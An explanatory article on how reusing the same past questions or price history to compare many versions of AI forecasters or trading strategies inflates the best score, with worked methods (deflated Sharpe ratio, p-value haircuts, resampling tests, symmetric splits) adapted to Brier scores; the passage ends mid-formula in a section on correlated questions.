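# Overfitting to reused test periods when measuring AI forecasting and research skill

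## How AI forecasters are tested on past events, and how reuse enters

Overfitting to a reused test period is an error in measuring predictive skill that occurs when developers score successive versions of a system on the same past events, then report the best score as though they had tested only that version. Traders who test strategies on historical prices have known about the problem for decades. It now also applies to AI forecasters, which assign probabilities to future events, and to AI research agents, which write and test predictive models or trading strategies with little human help.

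Most AI forecasters consist of a large language model inside a scaffold: the prompts, tools, search steps and aggregation code that developers build around it. Changing any of these makes a new version, and the developer wants to know whether it forecasts better than the old one.

### From a question to a score

A test starts with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a named person will be president of a country on a certain day. On the forecast date, the forecaster gives a probability that the answer will be yes, using only information available by then. The outcome becomes known on a later resolution date. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, writes the task as estimating P(Y(r) = 1 | data up to d), where d is the forecast date and Y(r) = 1 means the answer is yes at resolution date r.

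The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between forecast probabilities p and outcomes o, with yes coded as 1 and no as 0:

BS = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Zero is perfect and lower is better. A forecaster that always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

Suppose a forecaster gets four questions on 1 March, all due to resolve by the end of May, and gives probabilities of 80%, 30%, 60% and 10%. Only the first event happens. The squared errors are 0.04, 0.09, 0.36 and 0.01, so the Brier score, which is their mean, is 0.125. Nearly three quarters of the error comes from the third question, but 60% may have been an excellent forecast, since events with a true chance of 60% fail to happen four times in ten.

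*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a problem of sample size. Each question yields a single draw from the distribution that the forecaster is trying to describe, so telling a well-judged 70% from a poorly judged 60% takes many questions. Developers comparing versions try to detect gaps as small as those the paper reports. On its questions, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134 and GPT-5 scored 0.149, while a scaffold change that broke questions into subquestions moved the score from 0.141 to 0.132.

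### Why developers replay the past

The cleanest way to score a forecaster is a live test, in which it answers questions whose outcomes nobody knows yet and the developers wait for them to resolve. Bosse and colleagues generated their questions around the start of October 2025 and resolved them in the middle of January 2026. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) points out that the news, the mix of questions and the rival systems have all changed by the time such questions resolve. Nobody can rerun the previous quarter with the old prompt for comparison.

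Developers therefore use backtests, which replay past events and run a forecasting or trading system as if the outcomes were still unknown. In pastcasting, the version for forecasters, the system answers questions that have already resolved and may use only information that existed at a chosen past date. Developers get scores within hours, as FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, does with the replay benchmark it uses for its own development.

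Developers also have a good statistical reason to score every version on the same questions. In Murphy's tests, differences in difficulty between questions accounted for 62% of the variance in performance. Brier scores from different question sets are also hard to compare because the expected score depends on how often the events happen. As Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, a forecaster that only states the correct base rate b has an expected score of b(1 − b). That is 0.25 for coin-flip events and 0.0475 for events that happen 5% of the time. Comparing two versions question by question removes most of the noise from these differences.

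A shortage of usable test events also makes heavy reuse of them more likely. A language model cannot set aside what it learned in training, so a fair backtest can use only events that resolved after the model's knowledge cutoff (the date at which its training data stop) and before today. FutureSearch's *Backtesting with LLMs* puts the workable window at a few months, because going back a year or more would mean using an older and weaker model. Paleka and colleagues show that the window narrows as cutoffs move closer to release dates. Developers are often left with a single short test period, meaning the span of past time whose outcomes are used to score the system. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), for instance, poses all 287 of its questions at one date, July 1, 2026, which falls after the pretraining cutoffs of every model it evaluates.

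### A hundred prompts on 112 questions

Benjamin Wilson, an engineer at the forecasting platform Metaculus, automated the whole development cycle in 2025 with a program that started from the prompt Metaculus already used for its own bots. The program generated 25 alternatives, ran a language model with each on the same 112 questions, and scored the forecasts. It then made 25 more prompts from the five best, sometimes by merging prompts and sometimes by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro to improve one based on the reasoning behind its worst forecasts. It repeated this process until it had scored 100 prompts. Wilson then ran the top few on 230 questions that were not used in the search.

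Each of those prompts was a trial, meaning one version of a system scored on the test data, whether or not anyone reports the score. When a developer picks the best of several noisy scores, that score tends to be too high, because a version can win through luck as well as quality. This inflation is called selection bias. Wilson's search also involved adaptive reuse, in which a developer tests repeatedly on the same data and uses earlier scores to shape each new version.

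The finalist prompts' results on the 230 fresh questions differed greatly between models. On Wilson's scale, a constant 50% forecast scores 0, and higher is better. With the small model GPT-4.1-nano, the starting prompt scored −6.35 and one of the two finalists scored 11.72, a clear improvement. With GPT-4.1, the finalists scored 21.53 and 19.72 against the starting prompt's 15.02, though the error margins overlapped. With DeepSeek-R1, they scored 16.28 and 18.11, below the starting prompt's 20.30. These margins also overlapped, so the search through 100 prompts probably found no real improvement for that model.

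No outcome could have leaked into these scores, because Wilson's questions were still open. The program graded forecasts against the Metaculus crowd's probability instead. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a Metaculus review, reports that the optimized GPT-4.1 prompt later averaged 2.76 points per question in a live tournament, while its baseline averaged 4.71, over some 350 questions. The review's untested explanations include stale crowd forecasts and an unrepresentative set of questions, so selection bias is at most one of several possible causes.

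The four-question example shows, with real outcomes, how selection alone can improve a score. Suppose the developer edits the prompt and only the third forecast changes, from 60% to 40%. The event did not happen, so the Brier score improves from 0.125 to 0.075 and the developer keeps the edit. If the event had happened, the two scores would have swapped, and the developer would have kept the old prompt, again with a score of 0.075. If the event's true chance was 50%, neither prompt is better, and each averages 0.10 over the two possible outcomes. But the developer reports 0.075 either way. Nobody saw an answer in advance, so the whole gain from 0.10 to 0.075 comes from choosing the prompt after the outcome was known.

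This effect shrinks with more questions and grows with more trials. Two prompts that differ by a comma leave hardly more room for luck than one, so the effect depends on the effective number of trials rather than the raw count. The effective number is how many independent trials would leave as much room for luck as the actual, partly similar ones.

People who build these systems run into the problem too. *Strategy advice from AI forecasting bot makers* (2026) is a survey of entrants in a Metaculus tournament. One developer regretted changing the bot so fast that it was hard to know "whether there was signal or noise" in its progress. Another added several features without backtesting them and fell from 20th place to about 63rd, so abandoning backtests is not a good remedy.

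### How a test set turns into a validation set

The standard safeguard in machine learning is to keep three sets of data separate. Developers fit the system on training data, choose between versions on validation data, and score the chosen version once on test data. Wilson's 112 questions served as both training and validation data, and the 230 served as test data.

Forecasting questions have to be split into training and test sets by date. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a system that is trained on who will win an election and then tested on who will win the primaries, where knowing the election result can help it answer. Testing on a period later than every period used to build or choose the system is called out-of-time validation. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) follows this approach with ForecastBench, a benchmark that regularly publishes new questions. The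 paper assigns the benchmark's dated releases to training, validation and test sets, and removes repeats from the test set when the same question appears in several releases.

Whether data is a test set depends on how people use it. Once a developer reads the test score, changes something and scores again, they are using those questions to choose between versions. The questions are then a validation set, even if the file is still labelled a test set. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) describes this practice as common across machine learning. Organisers often withhold the official test labels, so researchers tune and report on the same substitute, such as the validation split of the image benchmark ImageNet or the development split of the language benchmark GLUE.

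Reuse can also enter without formal tuning. *Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts* (2026) warns that skill scores can rise when developers look at test results to choose a model's architecture, input features, thresholds or even the regions it covers. The paper classes this as leakage, although the outcomes enter only through the developers' choices and no later fact reaches the model itself. Such trials can easily go unreported. Murphy tried another forecaster's method for combining several forecasts, found that it did worse than a plain average on the ForecastBench questions, and dropped it. Readers can count this trial only because Murphy mentions it in a sentence, which does not give the score.

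A separate validation set helps reduce overfitting but may not eliminate it. In *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026), a program searched for better scaffolds. Choosing the final scaffold on validation data improved results on fresh test data in only some settings, and a gap between search scores and test scores remained.

### Four reasons a past score can exceed future skill

A system may do worse in future than in its backtest for four reasons: selection among trials, leakage, a test period whose outcomes happened to suit the system, and real change in the world.

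Leakage occurs when a system receives information from after the forecast date. In *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) distinguish leaks through a system's inputs from leaks through a model's weights, which occur when the training text contained the outcomes. Stated knowledge cutoffs only partly protect against leaks through the weights, because later rounds of training can add newer material.

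Search is the most obvious way for later information to reach a model. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, ran searches for about 390 resolved questions, restricted to pages from before each question opened. For 71% of the questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo, at least one page still contained major later information, typically because someone had updated an old article or because a sidebar showed recent headlines. When they gave a model the strongest leaks, on 93 questions chosen because some page gave the answer away, its Brier score fell from 0.242 to 0.108. That drop shows the effect of leakage at its worst, not its effect on an average backtest. Careful filtering can greatly reduce the problem. Murphy's audit flagged later information in 1.5% of the search results that got past four layers of defence.

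The choice of questions can also leak answers. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A forecaster who knows that the test takes place in 2025 and includes only resolved questions can deduce that the answer is no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in a 2024 dataset by Halawi and colleagues had resolved early and so needed no forecasting. In a dataset by Tao and colleagues, at least 10% were trivial for a similar reason.

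Questions written afterwards from news reports are worse, because news mostly covers things that happened. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the questions in one such dataset, by Dai and colleagues, are too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand, such as whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. They admit that this judgement is subjective. But they also trained a small 2021 language model on part of the data, and without any news it reached up to 80% accuracy on four-option questions, where random guessing gets 25%.

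A forecaster can score well because the test period happened to suit it, even without leakage or repeated trials. For example, a forecaster that leans towards the status quo will look strong after a quiet quarter. This luck can affect many questions at once when their answers depend on one event, such as a presidential election. New questions from the same months may not reveal the problem, so Paleka and colleagues recommend several separate backtest periods, with different forecast dates as well as different resolution dates.

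Real change differs from the rest because the old score may have been correct. A trading strategy can have an accurate Sharpe ratio (mean return, usually above a risk-free rate, divided by the standard deviation of returns) and then stop working because other traders notice the same pattern. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a benchmark on which language models' accuracy fell over four years as their training data went out of date, by 21.5% on true-or-false questions and 11.3% on multiple-choice questions.

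A model's score can fall on newer questions because its knowledge is ageing or because answers to older questions leaked into its training data, and the two can look the same. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) scored five leading models only on questions that had resolved at least 30 days after the models' training cutoffs, so no outcome could be in the training data. Four of the five still did better, relative to the human crowd, on the older questions than on the newer ones, a pattern an auditor would normally read as contamination. Zhang and Stadie prove that forecasts and outcomes alone cannot separate ageing from leakage, however many questions one adds. Separating them requires an outside reference, such as a comparable model that cannot have seen the answers. Zhang and Stadie's method audits one finished model at a time and does not measure how much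 of that model's score its developers gained by picking it from among many.

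## How much the best of many trials gains by luck

Statisticians can calculate how much selection inflates the best score in the simple case where all the versions are equally good and their scores differ only by noise. Most of the practical tools come from finance, where traders used computers to test thousands of strategies on the same price history long before anyone tested many prompts on the same questions.

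### The best of N equal versions

Suppose N versions have the same true skill and, for now, that higher scores are better. Each measured score equals that skill plus independent, normally distributed noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The average of the N scores will be close to the true skill, but the highest will tend to be above it. With two versions, the highest score exceeds the true skill by 0.56σ on average.

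For larger N, there is a good approximation to the maximum. Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw (mean 0, standard deviation 1) falls below x. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, gives the value that a draw falls below with a given probability, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33 because 99% of draws fall below 2.33. Each draw exceeds Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) with probability 1/N, so on average one of the N draws exceeds it. This value is a reasonable first guess at the maximum, but a little low. The chance that all N draws fall below it is (1 − 1/N)^N, or about 37% for large N, so the best draw exceeds it about 63% of the time.

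The correction comes from extreme value theory. When N is large, the maximum of N normal draws roughly follows a Gumbel distribution, a skewed curve with a long upper tail, once one shifts and rescales it. The shift is the first guess, a = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N). The scale b is the distance from a up to a second height, Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne)), where e ≈ 2.718 is the base of natural logarithms. A standard Gumbel distribution has mean γ ≈ 0.5772, the Euler–Mascheroni constant, so the expected maximum is about a + γb. Rearranging gives

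K(N) = (1 − γ)Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γΦ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))

The best of N equal versions therefore scores about K(N) × σ above its true skill. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, prove the approximation and apply it to trading strategies. For 100 versions the two heights are 2.33 and 2.68, and K(100) = 0.423 × 2.33 + 0.577 × 2.68 = 2.53. The same sum gives 1.57 for 10 versions and 3.26 for 1,000. (The exact values are slightly lower, 1.54 for 10 versions and 2.51 for 100.)

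K(N) grows slowly: it never exceeds √(2 ln N) and is only about 4.9 for a million versions. The first ten trials produce almost as much inflation as the next 990, so trying only a few versions already produces much of the inflation. Noise matters more than the number of trials. Since σ shrinks with the square root of the amount of test data, four times as much data halves the inflation at any N.

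The winner's expected luck is greatest, at Kσ, when all versions are equally skilled. Real versions differ in skill, and if their true skill has standard deviation τ, the expected luck falls to Kσ²/√(σ² + τ²). When τ = σ, this is about 0.71Kσ, and the winner's true skill exceeds the average version's by the same amount in expectation. A developer who subtracts the full Kσ from the winner's score will correct too much, on average, when versions differ in skill.

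### Minimum backtest length

If a trading strategy has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, its annual Sharpe ratio measured over y years has a standard deviation of about 1/√y. The best of N such strategies will therefore have a measured Sharpe ratio of about K(N)/√y. A trader who tries ten such strategies on one year of prices can expect the best to have a measured Sharpe ratio of 1.57, which many investors would find impressive.

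Bailey and colleagues turn this around to ask how long a backtest must be before luck alone stops producing a given Sharpe ratio. If SR* is the value that would impress the analyst, then

minimum backtest length ≈ (K(N)/SR*)² years

With SR* = 1, five years of data allow at most 45 independent strategies, and two years allow about 7. The calculation uses only the number of trials and the chosen SR*, so it gives no information about any particular strategy. Bailey and colleagues call the minimum length necessary but not sufficient to avoid overfitting, since a backtest can still overfit a longer sample.

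They also show that such a search can look ordinary. They generated about four years of daily prices as a random walk, which has no pattern, then looked for the best monthly trading rule. They tried 8,800 combinations of entry day, holding period, the loss at which the trader exits, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The best combination had an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.27. A test that treated it as the only rule tried gave less than a 1% chance that its true Sharpe ratio was below zero.

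By the formula, the best of 8,800 independent rules would have reached about 1.9 over four years. One random series is not enough to establish the reason for the gap, but many of the rules were near copies of each other. For example, entering on the eleventh day and holding for four days earns about the same as holding for five.

### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, offer a test for one selected strategy. It corrects for the number of trials, and also for returns that do not follow a normal distribution. The analyst first works out the Sharpe ratio that the best of N unskilled trials would reach on average:

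SR₀ = √V × K(N)

Here V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across the trials. The analyst then measures how far the winner stands above SR₀, in units of its own sampling error:

DSR = Φ[ (SR − SR₀)√(T − 1) / √(1 − g₃SR + ((g₄ − 1)/4)SR²) ]

SR is the winner's Sharpe ratio per period (per day, for daily returns) and T is the number of periods. The skewness g₃ is negative when large losses are more common than large gains. The kurtosis g₄ measures how often extreme returns occur, and equals 3 for a normal distribution. A result of 0.95 means that a strategy whose true Sharpe ratio was SR₀ would have scored below the winner 95% of the time, not that the winner has a 95% chance of being skilled.

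Suppose a trader tries 100 strategies on 1,250 trading days. Their annual Sharpe ratios have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the best is 2.0. The threshold is 0.5 × 2.53, or about 1.27 a year. If returns are normal, the deflated Sharpe ratio is about 0.95, which is the usual cutoff. If the best strategy instead earns small steady gains with occasional large losses, with skewness −3 and kurtosis 10, the deflated ratio drops to 0.92. If the trader had tried only this strategy, the threshold would have been zero and the deflated ratio above 0.999 in either case.

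N and V are the hardest inputs to obtain. Gençay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, gets both from a ledger in which a strategy-writing AI system automatically records every backtest. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) also keeps a ledger, but most of its 545 trials produced other kinds of scores, such as prediction losses, so there was no spread of Sharpe ratios to measure. The paper instead takes V from the theoretical sampling variance of a Sharpe ratio, (1 + SR²/2)/(T − 1). With only 139 test days, the threshold for its main strategy was 0.26 per day, or about 4 a year, far above anything the strategies achieved. A short test period combined with many trials can make it practically impossible to certify even a strategy with real skill.

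Gençay (2026), in *Can a search hold its own bar?*, proves that when V is measured from the trials, adding mediocre trials can lower the threshold. A new trial with an average score shrinks the measured spread √V by a fraction of about 1/(2N), while K(N) grows by only about 1/(2N ln N). If a developer adds 100 trials that all score exactly the average to an existing 100, the spread falls by 29%, K rises by 9%, and the threshold falls by 23%, although the winner is unchanged. Gençay suggests fixing a minimum for V in advance, or never letting the threshold fall during a search.

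### Haircuts from p-values

Investors have long used a rule of thumb that halves any backtested Sharpe ratio. Harvey and Liu (2013), in *Backtesting*, replace it with a "haircut" that depends on the number of tests and the strength of the result. Their simplest version, for independent tests, has four steps:

1. Multiply the Sharpe ratio by the square root of the number of periods to get a t-ratio, the mean return divided by its standard error.
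2. Convert the t-ratio into a p-value p, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the strategy has no skill.
3. Replace p with 1 − (1 − p)^N, the probability that at least one of N unskilled strategies would do as well.
4. Find the Sharpe ratio that would have produced this larger p-value in a single test.

An annual Sharpe ratio of 0.75 over twenty years of monthly returns has a p-value of 0.0008 if only one strategy was tested. Adjusting for 200 tests raises the p-value to 0.15, which corresponds to a Sharpe ratio of 0.32, about 60% lower. The formula for the expected maximum supports a similar conclusion, since the best of 200 unskilled strategies would average about 0.62 over twenty years by luck.

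Strong results lose much less than weak ones. With 50 tests, Harvey and Liu cut the Sharpe ratio from 0.43 to 0.21 for a strategy that buys shares with high earnings relative to price. For a strategy with a longer history that bets against volatile shares, the ratio falls only from 0.78 to 0.72. Halving every Sharpe ratio would reduce the second too much and, with more tests, the first too little.

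When tests are related, step 3 no longer holds exactly, so Harvey and Liu compare three standard adjustments. Bonferroni's method multiplies every p-value by the number of tests. Holm's method is slightly more lenient. Both are meant to avoid even one false discovery. The method of Benjamini, Hochberg and Yekutieli instead limits the expected share of false discoveries among the accepted strategies. In an example with six strategies, five pass when tested singly, one passes under Bonferroni, two under Holm and four under the third method. Harvey and Liu prefer the third method for finance, where an investor can spread money over many strategies and tolerate a few that don't work. A developer who will release a single forecaster has more reason to use Bonferroni's or Holm's method.

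The method needs only the Sharpe ratio, the length of the record, a significance level and the number of tests, which is often a guess. Harvey and Liu cite at least 316 published factors proposed to explain share returns, but nobody knows how many others failed and went unpublished. Any flaw in the Sharpe ratio also affects the haircut. For example, the ratio can understate the risk of a strategy that earns steady returns but has a small chance of a disastrous loss.

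### Resampling: White's Reality Check and Hansen's test

The econometrician Halbert White published another approach, called Reality Check, in 2000. The analyst estimates the distribution of the best score from the data, and so needs no formula for K(N) and no guess about how similar the trials are. The input is a table of how much better or worse each trial did in each period than a benchmark chosen beforehand.

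The analyst averages each trial's column and notes the largest average advantage, then draws periods at random from the table, with replacement, to make an artificial history of the same length. With returns, the analyst draws blocks of neighbouring periods to preserve patterns over time. Every trial gets the same draw, so trials that rise and fall together in the real data still do so in the artificial history. The analyst then subtracts each trial's original average from its new one, which imposes the assumption that no trial truly beats the benchmark, and again notes the largest advantage. The analyst repeats this thousands of times, and the p-value is the share of artificial histories in which the largest advantage is at least as large as the one in the real data.

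The subtraction treats every trial as if it only matched the benchmark, even the poor ones. A developer who includes fifty poor strategies therefore makes a real improvement harder to detect. Peter Hansen's 2005 test for superior predictive ability reduces this problem in two ways. It divides each trial's advantage by its standard error, so that one very noisy trial cannot dominate the maximum. It also keeps a trial below the benchmark in the artificial histories if the trial's measured performance was clearly worse, by roughly two standard errors in samples of a few hundred to a few thousand observations. Such a trial then rarely produces the maximum.

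Both tests show whether some trial beats the benchmark by more than luck would explain, but not how large the winner's true advantage is. A large p-value may only mean that the sample is short. Both tests also require the period-by-period results of the losing trials, which developers often throw away.

### Symmetric splits and the probability of backtest overfitting

A developer may care more about whether picking the top scorer works at all than about any one winner. *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) estimates how often the trial that scores best on one half of the data scores below the median on the other half.

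To estimate the probability of backtest overfitting, an analyst starts with a table of returns, with one row per period and one column per trial, and cuts the rows into an even number S of equal blocks. Each way of choosing half the blocks gives one split, with the chosen blocks used for selection and the rest for testing. Four blocks A, B, C and D allow six splits, such as selecting on A and B and testing on C and D, and sixteen blocks allow 12,870. In each split, the analyst finds the trial with the best score on the selection half, then looks up its rank among all N trials on the test half. Dividing the rank by N + 1 gives a relative rank ω between 0 and 1, where higher is better. The analyst then computes λ = ln(ω/(1 − ω)), which is negative when the winner did worse than the median. The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of splits in which λ is zero or below.

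The two halves are always the same size, and each is used for selection in one split and for testing in another. A drop in rank therefore cannot come from testing on a smaller or unusually difficult sample.

If all the trials are equally good and the halves are independent, the trial that wins in one half is as likely to rank above the median in the other as below it, so the result should be about 0.5. Bailey and colleagues got 0.55 when they applied the method to the monthly trading rules on a random walk. When they added a real monthly pattern to the prices, the figure fell to 0.13. In one of their simulations it approaches 1, only because they set every strategy's return over the whole period to exactly zero, so that a gain in one half meant a loss in the other.

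More data helps a good trial stand out. Bailey and colleagues placed one strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 among 99 with a Sharpe ratio of zero. The probability of overfitting was 0.7 to 0.8 with 1,000 daily returns and 0.4 to 0.5 with 2,000. When the good strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 2, the probability was only 0.1 to 0.2 with 1,000 returns.

A high value can be misleading when all the candidates are good. If a hundred strategies are equally profitable, picking the top scorer gives no advantage and the measure will be near 0.5, even though any of them would make money. Adding candidates that are bound to fail biases the measure downward, because they lower the median. When an optimiser uses earlier scores to choose its next step, Bailey and colleagues advise entering only the final result of each search, but this does not settle how to count the luck gained during the search.

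Bailey and colleagues also argue that testing on a single hold-out period is unreliable, partly because the method does not account for how many strategies the researcher tried. This criticism is fair when the researcher has already seen the data or will return to it after a failure. But if a developer scores one chosen version once on untouched data, selection does not inflate that score, however many versions competed earlier. Harvey and Liu agree that a true out-of-sample test is cleaner, but note that most trading strategies have no such data.

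None of these tools can detect unreported trials or leakage. Gençay planted a strategy that used future prices, and it passed both the deflated Sharpe test and the symmetric splits with a Sharpe ratio of 35. Such a strategy passes because it does well in every part of the sample and performs far better than luck could explain.

### From Sharpe ratios to Brier scores

A forecaster's squared errors on individual questions are similar to a return series. A developer can put them in a table with a row for each question and a column for each version, where lower numbers are better. A calibrated forecaster that always answers 80% has squared errors with a standard deviation of 0.24, which gives its Brier score a standard error of about 0.0056 on 1,810 independent questions. Most of that noise hardly affects which version wins, because a surprising outcome hurts every version. The noise that matters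 for selection is the part that differs between versions. A paired comparison removes the shared part by subtracting the two versions' errors on each question.

In one published comparison of AI forecasters, a paired difference on 1,810 questions had a 95% interval of ±0.003. Dividing by 1.96 gives a standard error of 0.0015. If both versions contribute equal and independent noise, each has a standard error of about 0.0011 (0.0015/√2). Multiplying this by K(N) gives the amount by which the best of N equally good versions appears better than it is. With 200 questions, the noise is about three times as large, because √(1,810/200) ≈ 3.

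| Versions tried | K(N) | Apparent gain, 1,810 questions | Apparent gain, 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.0017 | 0.0051 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 0.0027 | 0.0082 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 0.0035 | 0.0106 |

So the best of 100 equally good versions looks better than it is by about 0.003 on the large set and about 0.008 on the small one. The second figure is nearly as large as the 0.009 improvement that Bosse and colleagues found from breaking questions into subquestions, though they used live questions, so only the sizes can be compared. A developer choosing among 100 prompts on 200 questions could see a gain of about that size even if all the prompts were equally good.

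The table is an illustration, not a measurement of a real search. It assumes that all versions are equally skilled, that their separate noise is independent and equally large, and that average scores roughly follow a normal distribution. It also assumes that the two systems behind the ±0.003 interval differ from each other about as much as the developer's versions do. Small edits to one prompt would probably produce less separate noise, and so less inflation. Finally, the calculation assumes that the questions are independent, although questions about the same events are not, and that the developer chose every version before seeing any scores.

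Under the same assumptions, the equivalent of a minimum backtest length is a minimum number of questions. The separate noise is about 0.046 per question, so the best of 100 versions gains less than δ by luck, on average, if there are more than (2.53 × 0.046/δ)² questions. Keeping that average gain below 0.005 takes about 540 questions, and keeping it below 0.001 takes about 13,600.

The deflated Sharpe ratio needs more changes, because the Sharpe ratio, the number of periods and the corrections for skewness and kurtosis all describe a series of returns. A developer can replace them with the winner's improvement over a starting version, the standard error of that improvement, and a threshold of K(N) × σ. Suppose the winner of 100 prompts beats the original by 0.005 on the 1,810 questions. Taken alone, this improvement looks conclusive, at 3.3 standard errors above zero. Subtracting the threshold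 of 0.0027 leaves 0.0023, or about 1.5 standard errors, which gives a deflated value of 0.93.

Part of the method for haircutting Sharpe ratios also applies to measuring AI skill. Its adjustments for multiple tests need only p-values, which a paired comparison with the starting version provides. The step that converts the result back into a Sharpe ratio is unnecessary.

Resampling also works directly for forecasting questions, and is probably the best choice for a developer who has kept every version's forecasts. The developer draws questions instead of trading days, applies the same draw to all versions, and compares the real winner's advantage over the starting version with the largest advantages that luck produces. This method needs no separate correction for the skewed distribution of squared errors. An ordinary computer can do this quickly for a hundred versions and a few thousand questions.

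Symmetric splits also need almost no change. Bailey and colleagues designed them for any performance measure that an analyst can compute on part of the data, which includes the Brier score. Each block should contain questions from the same stretch of time, because scattering related questions at random would put near copies of the same event in both halves. A set of almost identical prompts will tend to score near 0.5. The developer can conclude from this that choosing between them was a waste of effort, but can learn little about how well any of them forecasts.

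### Why similar versions count as fewer trials

K(N) applies when the noise in each version's score is independent, which is rarely true for versions of one system. They share a language model, a search tool and most of a prompt, so they tend to make the same mistakes on the same questions. If the noise in every pair of versions has correlation ρ, each version's noise is the sum of a common part, which moves all scores together, and a separate part with standard deviation σ√(1 − ρ). Only the separate part can make one version beat another by luck, so the winner's expected luck falls to σ√(1 − ρ) × K(N).

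The best of 100 versions with a correlation of 0.5 gains about as much by luck as the best of 16 independent versions. At a correlation of 0.9, it gains less than the best of three independent versions would. This equivalent number of independent versions is the effective number of trials, and it can be far below the raw count. Gençay reports a similar gap between the two counts in searches by AI trading agents.

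Real searches tend to produce clusters of similar trials, such as thirty variations on one prompt and five on another. *Systematic Asset Allocation using Flexible Views for South African Markets* (2019) grouped 2,304 backtests by similarity and counted 9 independent trials. With 9 trials, the threshold was a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.11. The strategy's ratio of 0.09 fell short, and its deflated Sharpe ratio was 0.40. Counting all 2,304 backtests as independent, with the same spread of scores, would have made the threshold about 2.3 times as high.

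Another method estimates how many independent trials there were from the eigenvalues of the trials' correlation table, which show how many separate directions the trials vary in. The estimate is one for a hundred identical trials and a hundred for a hundred independent ones. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) applies this method to each strategy's settings rather than its returns. Doing the same with forecasters could mislead a developer, because a one-line change to a prompt may alter every forecast, while a complete rewrite may alter almost none. Comparing the versions' squared errors question by question is safer.

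The noise of 0.0011 in the Brier example comes from a paired difference, so it already excludes the luck that the two versions share. Reducing the number of trials to account for that same luck would correct for it twice and understate the inflation. Reducing the number to account for clusters of similar versions within the set is still reasonable. Resampling avoids the problem because it preserves the actual similarities between versions.

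A rough estimate of the effective number of trials is often good enough. Lowering that number from 100 to 50 reduces K by only a tenth, from 2.53 to 2.28. Lowering it to 7 reduces K to 1.39, a little over half its value at 100, so a developer needs to know whether a hundred prompts amount to dozens of different forecasters or only a handful.

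## Why questions from one period share their luck

Questions about the same few months are rarely independent, because a single event can settle many of them at once. A thousand questions from one period therefore provide less information than a thousand unrelated ones. The calculations so far treated questions as independent, so they underestimate how much the best of many versions gains by luck.

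### Betting on one outcome

Paleka and colleagues imagine a forecaster in September 2024 that must answer questions about American politics and the economy in 2025, such as whether the government will resume collecting student loan payments. Many of the answers depend on who wins the presidential election in November. An honest forecaster estimates each probability under a Republican win and under a Democratic win, then averages the two, weighted by how likely each win is. A forecaster could instead answer every question as if one result were certain. It will do badly if the other candidate wins, but if its guess is right, it will beat the honest forecaster across the whole set.

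Paleka and colleagues model this with coin flips. Someone first flips a hidden fair coin. If it lands heads, every later flip has a 2/3 chance of heads, and if it lands tails, every later flip has a 1/3 chance. Before any flips, the correct probability of heads on each later flip is 1/2, and an honest forecaster always gives 1/2. One gambler always gives 2/3 and another always gives 1/3.

The score for each flip is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so numbers closer to zero are better. The honest forecaster gets −0.69 per flip whichever way the hidden coin fell. The gambler who guessed the hidden coin correctly averages −0.64, and the other averages −0.87. Brier scores give the same order, at 0.222 for the lucky gambler, 0.25 for the honest forecaster and 0.333 for the unlucky gambler. Each gambler's Brier score averages 0.278 over both results of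 the hidden coin, which is worse than the honest forecaster's 0.25, but one of the gamblers nearly always gets the best score.

More questions make this worse. The honest forecaster has the best score about 14% of the time with 10 flips, about 4% with 100, and almost never with 1,000, because a longer run of flips shows more clearly which gambler was right.

Human forecasters have exploited this shared luck. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest, who chose answers to "maximize my probability of winning" rather than to make each one as accurate as possible. They leave open whether language models bet in the same way, since the models' answers are often inconsistent with one another. However, a developer who picks the best of many versions can end up with one that bets this way, even if nobody designed it to. Suppose 50 prompts make a model lean slightly towards one party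 and 50 others make it lean towards the rival party. After the election, the prompts that favoured the winner will fill the top of the ranking, and the developer may mistake that lean for skill.

Testing on several periods helps if each has its own hidden coin. When both gamblers repeat the same guess in every period, the honest forecaster ranks first about half the time over two periods and three quarters of the time over three. Extra periods help less when there are many versions to choose from, because eight versions can cover every combination of guesses over three periods, and one of them will then be right in all three.

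A new set of questions still shares its luck with the old set if only the resolution dates change. For forecasts made in September 2024, a correct bet on the US presidential election helps whether the questions resolve in early or late 2025. If the forecasts are made in December 2024 instead, every forecaster can know who won, and the bet gives no advantage. Changing the forecast date also has limits, since Paleka and colleagues note that an event like the COVID-19 pandemic affects almost every question of any importance.

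### What shared luck does to the noise

Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this, because people from the same village or household tend to give similar answers. Suppose n questions fall into clusters of m, and the errors on any two questions in the same cluster have correlation ρ. The variance of the average score is then

variance = (s²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

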